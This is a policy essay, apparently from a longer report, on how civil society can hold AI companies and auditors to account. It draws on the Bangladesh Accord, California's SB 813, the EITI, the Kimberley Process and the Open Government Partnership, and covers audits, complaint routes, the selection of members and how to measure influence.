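The two union federations used the last step twice. In 2016, they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had not pushed their suppliers to fix hazards on time or helped make the repairs affordable. The tribunal refused the brands' request to dismiss the claims early, and both cases settled. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The public never learned either brand's name. Confidentiality may have made the brands more willing to settle, but it also spared them bad publicity, which is the main pressure on companies to keep a pledge.

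The Accord covered more than 1,600 factories with about two million workers. When the contract ended in 2018, factories had fixed roughly 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections, by the Accord's own count, although most had missed deadlines. That figure measures repairs, not lives saved, and some factories would have made repairs anyway. Still, social auditors had been visiting the country's factories for years without achieving similar results.

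Brands had several reasons to sign. Campaigners had found well-known labels in the rubble. A draft was also ready. Two companies had signed an earlier version in 2012, but it needed four signatories to take effect. The contract capped each brand's yearly contribution to running the scheme at $500,000. Brands also often shared factories, so each gained from repairs that the others supported. Walmart and Gap still refused to join. Gap objected to the legal liability, and the two companies helped found a rival scheme that did not give unions an equal share of control.

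An AI company could sign a similar contract with unions and rights groups. If an auditor found that a safeguard had failed, the company might have 60 days to fix it. If it missed the deadline, any union or rights group that signed the contract could go to an arbitrator, who could order the company to publish the finding, pay for a second audit or withdraw a feature until it passes. Neither SAFA nor Appia is known to offer such a clause.

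Copying the brands' role as buyers would be harder. A hospital chain or a bank could promise a union that it would stop buying from a developer that ignored its auditors. But a clothing brand could choose from hundreds of other factories, while only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models. A threat to switch developers would be more believable for a specialised product with many suppliers, such as software for screening job applicants.

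Arbitration also costs money. IndustriALL and UNI represent millions of workers and could pay lawyers for years, which a three-person rights group can't do. A contract that gives small groups the right to bring cases should also set aside a fund to pay for those cases, controlled by someone other than the companies.

### The shield in SB 813

A statute can bind companies that would never sign such a contract, but it can also protect them. California's SB 813 was a bill about how long occupational therapists keep their records until State Senator Jerry McNerney replaced its text with a plan for certifying AI. The plan initially gave companies a good deal of protection.

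Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone, the certificate would have been a complete defence against the claim unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that April, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer.

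The proposal was less multi-stakeholder than its name suggested. Any private body could apply to become an MRO, and no outside group was guaranteed a seat. An MRO would have audited itself on its board, its funding and how well it represented civil society. The attorney general had to designate at least one MRO and couldn't change an applicant's plan. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, thought only a handful of bodies would qualify, including itself.

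The bill changed a great deal over the next 17 months:

| Version | Who supervises the checkers | Effect in court if the product causes harm | Civil society's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general designates private MROs | A certificate defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct | MROs report on how well they represent it |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The same, with rules on conflicts of interest | The court presumes the developer took care until the injured person brings contrary evidence | Stakeholders give input on the rules |
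| January 2026 | A state commission designates independent verification organisations (IVOs) | No special protection | It can comment on the commission's findings |
| June–July 2026 | A seven-member commission writes the standards for auditors | An audit is relevant but not conclusive (a July amendment) | One seat for civil society and one for workers |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency designates auditors as IVOs | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | The agency consults it "as appropriate" |

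Consumer groups and lawyers for injured people argued hardest against the shield. The Consumer Attorneys of California said that courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account, and that an injured person shouldn't lose the right to sue because of poor ones. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity wrote jointly that a developer could recklessly cut corners and still be protected. They also objected to handing a public regulator's work to private bodies.

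The committee's staff added that MROs would have the usual reason to please their clients, and that a certified company would have little reason to look for new dangers.

Supporters, including academics and civil society experts, replied that AI changes too fast for an ordinary agency and that independent experts could update standards more quickly. That is a fair case for private checkers, but it doesn't justify letting a certificate stop a lawsuit. The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, but because they feared that MROs would leave out companies' views.

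McNerney agreed to weaken the shield at the April hearing. By January 2026 the bill's provisions no longer included it, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), although an old cost estimate in the same document was still based on it. By then Fathom was defending the bill by comparing IVOs to the private bodies behind US accounting standards and green-building ratings. The consumer groups still opposed the bill, and the digital rights group EFF had joined them.

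### Two seats that disappeared

In June 2026, civil society came close to getting a seat on the proposed commission, which it had lacked in every earlier version. The commission would have seven members: two from business, an academic, an accountancy official, the attorney general, a civil society representative and a workers' representative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the argument over who would appoint the last two. The governor would have appointed both, but Encode, an AI policy group, wanted lawmakers to choose some of the commission so that no single branch of government could dominate it. McNerney agreed to let the Assembly speaker appoint the civil society member and the Senate Rules Committee appoint the workers' representative.

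The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people couldn't have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as medicine, finance and transport. The committee suggested that extra staff or specialist working groups could remedy this. The Chamber also questioned whether the commission would have to follow the usual public rule-making procedure. TechNet warned that companies would face conflicting rules from different states.

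The final law has working groups but no commission. The Chamber's objection may have led to this change, but cost or reluctance to create another public body could explain it equally well, so the change doesn't prove that industry got the seats removed.

The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A safety nonprofit might supply some of those experts, but unions, consumer bodies and civil rights groups have no guaranteed place. The agency consults them as appropriate, alongside auditors, AI companies and standards bodies.

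### What SB 813 requires now

By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for suspending one. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. An IVO may take a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure on the IVO, but the company can still hire a more lenient one next time.

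Each IVO must also send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any changes in its funding that could affect its independence. If it removes sensitive material from the report, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These reports cover the auditor, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish the audit of a particular model.

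The statute also does not require a company to have an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The main penalty falls on the auditor, which can lose its designation. A developer that receives a terrible report can keep selling its model unless it has broken another law.

An injured person can still sue, and the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is only one piece of evidence. That is far better for victims than the 2025 bill, but it creates a new problem, because an audit that finds faults could help the person suing. A cautious company lawyer might advise against commissioning a voluntary audit, or ask for one too narrow to find much. Large customers and insurers could counter this by refusing to deal with companies that have no recent audit.

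A rights group in California still has time to use the law. It can ask the agency for a place in the working groups and for designation criteria that require IVOs to publish a summary of every audit. The statute doesn't guarantee either, but the agency has more than a year to write the rules, and company engineers will take part.

### Bills that make audits compulsory

Lawmakers elsewhere have gone further. The same Assembly analysis describes Illinois SB 315, the Great American AI Act (a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan), and proposals that Anthropic published in June 2026.

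| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's June proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Hire a third party to audit compliance with the law | Hire a licensed IVO to check compliance and the adequacy of safeguards | Engage an independent evaluator to review the company's risk report |
| Trigger | Every year, for frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Twice a year, for large frontier developers | Regularly, starting within six months of enactment |
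| Who pays the evaluator | The developer hires the auditor | The developer hires the IVO | Government money or a pooled fund is an option |
| What follows a bad finding | Public summary; the attorney general and the state emergency agency can get the full report | A federal centre can refer the case to the US attorney general | The evaluator publishes its review; Anthropic's chief executive also wants power to block or reverse a release |

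The Illinois bill would make auditors explain any material departure from the law, list their conflicts of interest and describe what evidence they saw. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The bill's familiar weakness is that the audited company chooses the auditor. The attorney general could also read a damning report and do nothing, and outsiders would have only the summary to argue from.

Anthropic's proposals have better terms on funding and publication. The company would generally let evaluators publish freely, including criticism of how the developer behaved during the review, as long as they protect confidential information. But the testing that Dario Amodei wants to make compulsory covers only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI-driven research that could speed up the other three. It leaves out discrimination and surveillance, so a civil rights group could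 support the whole package and still have no finding to enforce. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 is worth reading closely on the same points, especially whether pooled funding is required or still only suggested.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require frontier labs to have embedded evaluators. For an outsider, the important clause in such a law determines whether an evaluator can take a warning to an official who can stop a release.

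The November 2026 elections make the federal bills' prospects more uncertain. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and a supporter has to reintroduce it in the next. A company's draft has no legal standing until a member of Congress introduces it. In Illinois, the legislature had passed SB 315 by late May, and Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. The state constitution gave him until late August at the latest to veto it, so the bill is law unless he did.

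### Who can start a case

An auditor looks at what the contract covers, on dates set in advance. People harmed by a system may know about a problem months before an audit, but they need a way to make someone investigate it.

If a hiring model ranks Black applicants lower, each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Nobody can prove discrimination from one case, and most applicants will never learn that a model was involved. A complaints procedure that requires proof of personal harm would exclude them all. A better procedure would let an organisation complain on behalf of a group and require only a credible reason for suspicion, such as the model ranking test applications differently when only the name changes.

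Being able to file a complaint isn't enough if no one can enforce the result. Families of victims of the Ali Enterprises fire brought a complaint against RINA, but the Italian office that handled it couldn't force the company to pay. In Bangladesh, factory workers could report dangers to the Accord's own safety staff and ask them to keep their names confidential. Workers couldn't start an arbitration themselves, but some unions could, and those unions had members in the factories and a reason to listen.

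The existing routes for complaints about AI are patchy. The EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to provide the complainant with a remedy. For general-purpose models, the Act gives companies that build on a model an explicit right to complain to the EU's AI Office. Rights groups have no matching right, so they may need to find such a company willing to complain.

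The right to report auditors under California's AB 1405 helps if an auditor hid a failure, but not if the auditor reported it honestly and the company ignored it. The injured person can then only sue, which is expensive and slow. The Paris call's planned channels are for whistleblowers, who usually work in or near the company. The White House accord has no complaints procedure.

Companies reasonably worry that an open complaints procedure would attract rivals and people with no real case. A framework could address this by appointing a screener whom the companies can't remove, who would review complaints within 30 days and publish a short reason for each rejection. If a complaint passed, an auditor whom the company didn't choose would investigate, and the complainant would see the result and could appeal to an arbitrator. The framework would also need to forbid retaliation, including cutting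 off a researcher's access to a model they need to test. A consortium could put these rules in its membership contract, which a company would have to accept to get the certificate.

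## Keeping civil society's role intact after launch

A complaints procedure is useful only while independent groups remain to use it. Governments and companies rarely abolish civil society's seats, because that would cause a scandal. They can more easily weaken the people who hold the seats, or conduct the important business elsewhere, without changing the charter.

| What changes | What an observer would notice |
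|---|---|
| Friendly groups replace critical ones | Someone outside civil society runs the selection, or unfamiliar groups turn up just before a renewal and defend the organiser |
| Money dries up | Groups send fewer people, or need official approval for each grant |
| Critics face threats | Members stop speaking in public, can't travel or end up in court |
| The scope narrows | Awkward topics fall off the agenda, or reports leave the same boxes blank every year |
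| Decisions move to informal meetings | Papers arrive late, and members learn of decisions from third parties |

A single sign proves little, because a group may miss meetings when it has more urgent work, and a body may drop a topic because it has dealt with it. Later changes are easier to spot if someone records in the first year who attends, who pays them and what they discuss.

### How EITI works

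The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) has long dealt with these problems, partly because weakening civil society is a breach of its rules. It began in 2003 in response to secrecy about what oil, gas and mining companies pay governments. More than 50 countries have committed to its standard, under which companies publish what they pay and governments publish what they receive.

In each country, a multi-stakeholder group of government, company and civil society members runs the work. In Gabon, for example, each side has an equal share of the seats, according to allAfrica's *La Société Civile renouvelle ses représentants au sein du groupe multipartite*.

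The basic check is reconciliation. Suppose a mining company reports paying $50 million in royalties and the treasury reports receiving $46 million. The $4 million difference could come from a bookkeeping error, a payment that arrived after the year ended, or theft, so someone independent asks both sides for their records.

Reconciliation can't detect a bad deal. If a minister agreed to an absurdly low royalty, the company and the treasury would report the same payment, so the accounts would match. Someone has to be free to ask in public why the rate is so low.

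EITI therefore has a civil-society protocol covering expression, operation, association, engagement and access to decision-making. EITI's *Protocol* tells reviewers to look for limits on freedom of speech or movement, for example, and to check that civil society members can consult organisations outside the group. It also protects people without a seat. Civil society members of EITI's international board explain in Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space* that the protocol applies to any civil society representatives who express views on how a country governs its natural resources.

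EITI periodically reviews whether each country meets its standard. It calls this "validation", although the reviewers don't assess the standard itself. The international board, which includes governments, companies and civil society, can then order corrections, place the country under "enhanced scrutiny", suspend it or remove it as a member.

### Azerbaijan walks out

According to the withdrawal statement in Turan's *Azerbaijan Announces Withdrawal from EITI*, Azerbaijan was the first country to join EITI, the first to publish a report, in 2005, and the first to meet all of EITI's requirements, in 2009.

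Azerbaijan's record on payments stayed respectable while conditions for independent groups got worse. In April 2015, EITI downgraded the country from full member to candidate. JAMnews' *Azerbaijan’s membership in the prestigious international organization suspended* lists EITI's demands: simpler registration of grants and donors, an end to travel bans on activists, and access to their frozen bank accounts. They covered two of the signs in the table, money and threats.

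In October 2016, the board found that Azerbaijan had made meaningful progress overall but fell short on civil society, and gave the government four months to fix the remaining problems. According to Turan, an Azerbaijani news agency, pro-government organisations then lobbied for the government, claiming that it had already eased the grant rules, lifted the travel bans and released the accounts. Other organisations disputed this. A board member in another country would have heard Azerbaijani civil society groups contradicting each other, and could easily have concluded that the facts were unclear.

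Human Rights Watch (2017) called Azerbaijan's January 2017 changes superficial and reported that the authorities had jailed Mehman Huseynov, a popular journalist who exposed corruption, in early March. On 9 March, the EITI board suspended Azerbaijan. EITI's *Decision on the suspension of Azerbaijan* (2017) welcomed the government's steps but found that the government had not fully met the conditions on civil society.

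Azerbaijan's government quit EITI at once. Shahmar Movsumov, who ran the state oil fund, asked EITI to remove the country from its list "immediately". CESD, a think tank in Baku, notes that he also chaired the national multi-stakeholder group, where civil society was supposed to be an equal partner.

Leaving EITI seems to have harmed Azerbaijan's government little. International lenders had promised to tie their support to EITI's human rights guarantees, so the exit put them in a difficult position, according to Eurasianet's *Azerbaijan, Dropping Out of Transparency Initiative, Issues Challenge to Foreign Investors*. But the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development kept working on a loan for a $40 billion gas pipeline project. The bank's president told an interviewer that "quite a lot of people" were worried about some of EITI's criteria, APA reported.

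The suspension stopped Azerbaijan from using EITI membership as evidence of openness while it jailed critics, but it didn't make those critics safer. When the government then left the EITI, the critics lost a forum where officials had to listen to them.

### The American tax figures

The United States left EITI as an implementing country in November 2017, for a different reason. Its multi-stakeholder group had devised a simple way for companies to report their income tax payments, but EITI's chair said most companies declined to use it. Congress had also struck down a regulation that would have made oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments, which the chair called a setback.

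In its withdrawal letter, quoted by WGBH (2017), the government wrote that EITI did not "fully account for the U.S. legal framework". Officials had earlier named the Trade Secrets Act and tax-reporting laws among the obstacles. Jana Morgan, who directed the US branch of the campaign network Publish What You Pay, blamed the companies. According to a statement in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Trump Administration Further Erodes US Leadership on Combatting Corruption* (2017), all but a handful had refused to disclose their taxes, though US law didn't prevent voluntary disclosure.

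Both explanations can be partly right. Confidentiality laws may stop officials from publishing a company's tax payments, but they don't stop the company from publishing them itself. EITI's requirement therefore depended on the consent of the companies it covered, and most did not consent.

The American campaigners kept their seats and could still speak, and they helped run a functioning group. But most companies left their income tax figure, one of the most important numbers, blank in the group's reports, and an outsider could have seen the gap by reading them.

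### Whether EITI has worked

*Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* (Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, 2017) identified EITI's goals and compared them with the findings of earlier evaluations. U4's *Has the EITI been successful?*, a brief by the same researchers, reviews 50 evaluations. It concludes that EITI spread the idea that governments should disclose their revenue from oil, gas and mining, established its standard and made disclosure routine. The evidence that joining EITI leads to development is much weaker, because few studies could show how publishing payments would improve people's lives or could rule out other causes.

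The method also limits how much the review can show. 3ie's *Africa Evidence Gap Map*, a database of evaluations, puts the number of studies at 45, describes the method as vote counting and gives the review a low confidence rating. Vote counting means tallying how many studies found a benefit and how many didn't. A large, careful study counts the same as a small, weak one, and the total doesn't show how big any benefit was.

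Countries also choose whether to join. A government that joins may already be planning reforms, so it could do better than its neighbours even if EITI did nothing. Or it may have joined because donors were worried about corruption, which would make EITI look less effective than it is.

In a recent progress report, EITI describes discrepancies and suspicious transactions in Cameroon and Liberia that led to investigations or action by regulators. These results are useful if they hold up, but EITI selected the examples itself, and they don't show whether the results came from the work of civil society, an accountant or a civil servant.

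The board members writing for the Natural Resource Governance Institute say the evidence shows that joining EITI usually doesn't improve civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise and speak. They treat that freedom as something EITI needs to work.

### Countries under suspension

In March 2026, EITI's *Countries* page listed six suspended members. Cameroon, the Central African Republic and Mexico had failed the requirements on stakeholder engagement. Ethiopia had missed a reporting deadline, and Guatemala had made too little progress. The page gave no reason for São Tomé and Príncipe's suspension. Madagascar and Tanzania were under enhanced scrutiny.

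Unlike Azerbaijan, Cameroon wants to return to EITI. EITI's board suspended it on 29 February 2024, after a review scored it 53 out of 100. According to Business in Cameroon's *Cameroon suspended from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2024), EITI objected to breaches of freedom of expression and association. It also criticised civil society, because most of its representatives in the national group weren't accountable to the organisations they spoke for.

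In October 2026, Cameroon's acting mines minister, Fuh Calistus Gentry, met EITI's chair to ask for an end to the suspension. Camer.be's *Cameroun* (2026) reports that officials had discussed a procedure for complaints about restrictions on civil society and sent a questionnaire to the organisations concerned. The government also promised more staff for the national secretariat and a timetable for publishing oil contracts. The complaints procedure could help a critic who faces harassment, though a larger secretariat probably wouldn't.

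Suspension has therefore kept the subject on Cameroon's agenda for more than two and a half years, which is more than it achieved in Azerbaijan. It is an incentive only for governments that want to be members, and it achieved even less in Myanmar. EITI suspended Myanmar in February 2021, after the military coup, and removed it three years later because conditions for civil society had deteriorated further (EITI, 2024).

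After a cabinet meeting in December 2026, Burkina Faso announced that it would withdraw from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative and set up a national body to oversee mining, according to Africanews' *Burkina Faso withdraws from global extractive transparency initiative* (2026). The new body will monitor transparency and investigate the sector, but it will report to national authorities. The article doesn't mention seats for civil society or companies.

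### Conflict diamonds and the narrow definition

The Kimberley Process is a certification scheme that governments, the diamond industry and civil society groups set up to keep "conflict diamonds" out of the trade. Since 2003, its rules have required a certificate for every shipment of rough diamonds between participating countries. The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the EU and its members counting as one participant.

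Under the Kimberley Process, a conflict diamond is a rough diamond that rebel movements or their allies use to finance a war against a legitimate government. This definition fitted the wars of the 1990s in Angola and Sierra Leone, which had prompted the scheme, but it leaves out diamonds that a government's own soldiers obtain by killing miners.

The Kimberley Process says it prevents 99.8 per cent of the worldwide trade in conflict diamonds, according to The Indian Express' *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026). Even if that figure is accurate, it covers only diamonds that meet the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, which leaves out those linked to violence by an army or a private security firm.

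Under the scheme's consensus rule, any one government can block a new definition. Industry and civil society take part as observers, who can propose a text and argue for it but can't block a decision.

The weakness became obvious in Zimbabwe. The army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners, according to Global Witness, an investigative group that had helped to found the Kimberley Process. Because the killers were government soldiers, the stones fell outside the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds. The scheme still held up exports from Marange for a time, and the industry cited this as proof that the scheme had "teeth".

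In June 2011, civil society groups walked out of a Kimberley Process meeting in Kinshasa. They said in a statement that the scheme couldn't hold rule-breakers to account and that respect for its three-sided structure was eroding (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, 2011). They were also shocked that the other members had stayed silent when Zimbabwe's minister insulted participants.

The civil society groups boycotted the next meeting, in November. Global Witness reported that the governments at the meeting authorised exports by two companies working in Marange. The groups had no vote, so their boycott couldn't delay the decision.

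Global Witness left the scheme for good in December. It cited Zimbabwe, diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire's civil conflict and years of rule-breaking by Venezuela, and said the scheme had become "an accomplice to diamond laundering". The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, asked Global Witness to reconsider, saying "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged" (JCK, a jewellery trade magazine).

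### Fifteen years of reform attempts

Most of the other groups stayed in the coalition, and the industry eventually supported them on the definition. In 2018, the coalition, the World Diamond Council and Canada jointly proposed widening it to cover systematic violence, forced labour and the worst forms of child labour, according to IPIS's *KP Civil Society disappointed by resistance to reform in the Kimberley Process* (2018). The governments resisted, and a three-year round of reform ended in New Delhi in 2019 with what the coalition called insignificant changes (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *Press release on behalf of the Civil Society Coalition*).

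The next serious attempt came up for decision in Dubai in November 2025. The proposed text, which the coalition, the World Diamond Council and the association of African diamond producers had worked on for three years, would have covered violence by state or private actors. The council's president, Feriel Zerouki, said that every African producer supported it, and accused anyone planning a veto of wanting the scheme to stall (Jewellery Monthly's *Kimberley Process Urged to Adopt Expanded Definition of Conflict Diamonds* (2025)). Delegates failed to agree for the third year in a row, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025).

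The obstacle to the broader rule was a decision process that let any one government block it. The usual theory of capture doesn't explain the outcome well, since the regulated industry was asking for the change. Diamond sellers had a commercial reason to want it, because customers who hear about killings at a mine don't care whether the killers were rebels.

The coalition did see some progress. In its closing speech in Dubai, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition expressed relief at how its language on "systematic or widespread violence" had fared after more than eight years of pushing (*No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025)). The EU used the same phrase in its own statement a few days later (EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025)), but diplomatic statements do not change which diamonds get a certificate.

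Governments met again in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026) lists four decisions that India's commerce ministry announced, covering the secretariat's funding for 2027 to 2029, its 2027 budget, continuity of leadership, and the choice of Armenia as the next vice-chair. None of the four changed the definition.

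The scheme's scope narrowed because the violence changed while the definition stayed the same. A charter can guard against this by having the definition expire on a set date unless members vote to renew it, so that those who want to keep the old version also have to win a vote.

### The Open Government Partnership's response procedure

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) is an international body whose member governments agree with civil society on plans for greater openness. In September 2014, it adopted the Response Policy, a procedure for dealing with governments that undermine its values. A letter of concern starts a case, a subcommittee examines it, and the steering committee, made up of governments and civil society, decides what to do.

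Azerbaijan was the first country penalized under the Open Government Partnership's policy, a year after EITI downgraded it. In May 2016, the committee voted 16 to three, with three abstentions, to make it "inactive". Turan's *Azerbaijan’s membership in the Open Government Partnership is lowered* cites Gubad Ibadoghlu, a leading figure in the country's coalition for openness in oil and mining, for the count. Azerbaijan later detained Ibadoghlu, and EITI's chair wrote to the president about the case.

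An inactive government can't vote in OGP elections and can attend events only as an observer, but it still gets help with reform (Open Government Partnership). While inactive, Azerbaijan produced a roadmap and appointed a senior official to the process, according to the timeline in Open Government Partnership's *Response Policy Case*. The committee extended the suspension in 2018. On 21 July 2023, it made the suspension permanent because the overall environment had not improved (Open Government Partnership (2023)). To return, Azerbaijan must meet the entry criteria again, including a values check.

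The partnership was very patient, taking more than seven years to go from the first penalty to the last, and this gave the government time to offer plans and appointments instead of change. But outsiders could at least see from the inactive status that something was wrong. The partnership was also applying the policy to Hungary in 2016, and Hungary left that December.

### Staying or leaving

| Group | Choice | What it achieved | What it cost |
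|---|---|---|---|
| Global Witness | Left the Kimberley Process in 2011 | Took a founder's name off certificates it no longer trusted | Its place in the talks on the definition |
| The rest of the Kimberley coalition | Mostly stayed | A wider definition that industry, African producers and the EU supported | Years of work without a change in the rule, while the scheme could still present itself as three-sided |
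| Azerbaijani campaigners | Stayed in EITI until their government quit | A public finding against the government | Harassment, and then the loss of the forum |
| American campaigners | Stayed in EITI until their government quit | A procedure for reporting income tax | Years of meetings about figures that most companies never supplied |

Neither leaving nor staying had changed the definition of a conflict diamond by the end of 2026, and leaving didn't stop the Marange exports. On this evidence, a group can't assume that staying will give it more influence or that leaving will persuade the others to change course.

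A departure can help the groups that stay by making their own threat to leave more believable. One of them told JCK that it would press for reforms for another year, and that if nothing happened, other human rights groups would have "the same discussion Global Witness is". Another coalition member, Partnership Africa Canada, did leave in December 2017, by then renamed IMPACT. But each exit leaves fewer experienced people to argue for reform, and those who stay may have to explain to their supporters why they stayed.

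How much it matters when civil society groups leave depends largely on the rules. When privacy advocates left the US facial-recognition talks, Access Now left the Partnership on AI and EFF left the Global Network Initiative, all three bodies carried on. An EITI country can't carry on so easily, because without active civil society members it breaches the standard and risks suspension. A framework could get the same effect by requiring at least two civil society members to be present for any decision to count. A walkout would then stop the work until the other members dealt with the complaint.

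A quorum rule is open to abuse if two friendly groups can make up the quorum, so its effectiveness depends on who fills the seats. It also needs a time limit, because otherwise one side could block the body's work for years by staying away. After 90 days, for example, an outside mediator could decide whether the complaint justified the absence.

A group can also decide before joining what would make it leave, and tell the organiser. It might say that it will leave if the audit reports aren't published by a set date, or if the body expels a critic. Deciding early also helps the group itself, since people who have spent years on a committee find it hard to admit that it won't improve.

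### Who picks the next members

Civil society in Guyana nearly lost control of its seats on the country's EITI group through an administrative step. The group gets new members every three years, and Policy Forum Guyana, a network of civic organisations, had long coordinated the selection of civil society's members. It advertised for applicants on 21 January 2025 and had sent its nominees to the minister by 9 April (Kaieteur News, 2026).

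In August, the forum learned from EITI's international secretariat that the ministry had given the job to someone else. According to Kaieteur News (2025), the ministry's website named Komal Singh, president of the Private Sector Commission, a business body. The ministry denied trying to displace the forum. It said its own process had begun on 29 January, eight days after the forum's advertisement but months before the people whose seats were at stake heard about the change.

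The ministry then advertised for a "convener" to run the selection. *GYEITI CSO Convener* (2025), from Guyana's Ministry of Natural Resources, sensibly bars the convener from sitting in the group. But the minister appoints the convener for six years, which is two terms of the group. The first appointee, Ivor English, acknowledged that he was a gold miner and might expand his business. He and the ministry pointed to his integrity and his work with the church and non-governmental organisations (Demerara Waves).

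Even if English ran the meeting fairly, who may vote at it is a larger problem, because the government maintains that the Private Sector Commission, a business lobby, counts as civil society. If the commission can help choose civil society's members, companies have a say in two of the group's three sides.

Gabon managed this better in November 2026, when civil society organisations elected four representatives themselves, with separate seats for subjects such as mining and the environment. The World Bank and the interior ministry observed the vote. One network without a seat voted and promised to monitor the representatives, which is a start on the accountability that EITI found missing in Cameroon.

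A charter should name the convener or let civil society choose one, and define which organisations may vote. The other sides could challenge a nominee only on published grounds, such as a conflict of interest. Sitting members should stay until their successors take over, so that an organiser can't empty the seats by delaying the selection.

### Money, review and suspension

None of the three initiatives has clearly succeeded in protecting civil society's funding. The Azerbaijani case shows that a grant is worth little if the government can refuse to register it or freeze the account. EITI was right to treat the freedom to receive and spend money as part of participation. The Kimberley governments committed funds to their secretariat for three years, which shows that they can make commitments of that length. The EITI board members recommend that the governments supporting the initiative give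 local groups flexible, multi-year grants.

Outside review has a better record. In Azerbaijan, the reviewers had a list of things to check, so the EITI board did not have to rely on assurances from the government and organisations friendly to it. Campaigners can prepare evidence in the same form, and PWYP and ICNL's *Assessing civil society engagement in the EITI process* takes them through the five parts of the EITI's civil society protocol. If complaining would put local people in danger, groups abroad can submit the evidence for them.

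But reviews are too rare to catch problems early. Cameroon's next regular review isn't due until 2028. The board members want every national group to discuss civic space at least once a quarter. EITI's standard already says groups are "expected" to monitor it, and the board members want to change that to "must" in the next revision, planned by 2028.

They also complain that EITI often fails to use its tools, through ignorance or lack of political will. In the Philippines in 2022, the national process broke down, and even civil society's representatives on the international board were ignored. When an EITI delegation visited Guyana in January 2026, those representatives could not join it. Guyana's natural resources minister gained a seat on the board in June, six weeks after the review of his country had begun (OilNOW's *Guyana secures seat on international EITI board* (2026)). He should have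 no part in deciding the review's result, and a good rule would bar him automatically.

Board members will always hesitate to act against a colleague's government or a large funder, so the civil society members want some responses to start automatically, or nearly so, when a warning sign appears. For example, the arrest of a member, or a selection that civil society didn't run, could trigger an outside inquiry within 30 days unless the board voted to stop it.

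## Judging whether participation made a difference

Civil society groups can keep their seats, funding and freedom to speak for ten years without changing any rules. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant, or a group deciding whether to stay, therefore has to compare what civil society groups asked for with what companies are now required to do.

### Following a demand through the drafts

An outside judge can make this comparison in five steps, mostly from documents.

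1. List what civil society groups asked for, using letters and submissions they wrote before the decision. A list drawn up afterwards will tend to favour the demands that succeeded. Each group should also mark the two or three demands it cares about most, because ten small changes of wording can be worth less than one new test.
2. Find each demand in every draft and in the final text, and compare what a company would have to do under each version. "Must test for discrimination" and "may consider discrimination" both mention the subject, but only one creates any work.
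3. Record the reason for each refusal, who gave it and whether anyone could check it.
4. Work out who could have blocked the demand, including companies with no vote that could refuse to sign.
5. Ask what would have happened without the group.

The EU's Code of Practice had four published versions, so anyone can see that the third stopped requiring an assessment of discrimination, which was a loss for rights groups.

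The last step, showing that the group caused the change, is the hardest because nobody can rerun the process without the group. An evaluator can check whether the change was already in a draft before the group commented, and whether a government also wanted it. The evaluator can also interview drafters and company staff separately, without telling them what the group claims to have achieved.

| What happened to the demand | What it suggests |
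|---|---|
| Drafters adopted it although companies objected | Probably real influence, unless someone more powerful wanted the same thing |
| Drafters adopted it and companies wanted it too | It may well have happened anyway |
| Drafters adopted it in softer words | Some influence, if companies still have to do something new |
| Drafters refused it and gave a reason | The group got a hearing, if the reason answers its argument |
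| Drafters refused it without a reason | No sign of influence |
| The group never asked because it seemed hopeless | The documents won't show this, so someone has to ask the group |

Some influence does not show in the final text. A group might persuade the organisers to drop a bad clause before they publish anything, so anyone assessing the group's influence should also ask to see discarded drafts.

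### Why attendance proves little

Organisers usually report how many people took part, because that is easy to count. In September 2025, techUK (2025), the trade association for British technology companies, reported that it had brought together over 50 experts, including people from civil society, to discuss the "responsible AI profession". It worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. The British government had published its plan for such a profession a week earlier, so the experts could at most influence how officials carried it out.

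The number of comments is also a poor measure of whether participation made a difference. A bad draft may attract more comments than a good one, and 200 of them may be copies of the same letter.

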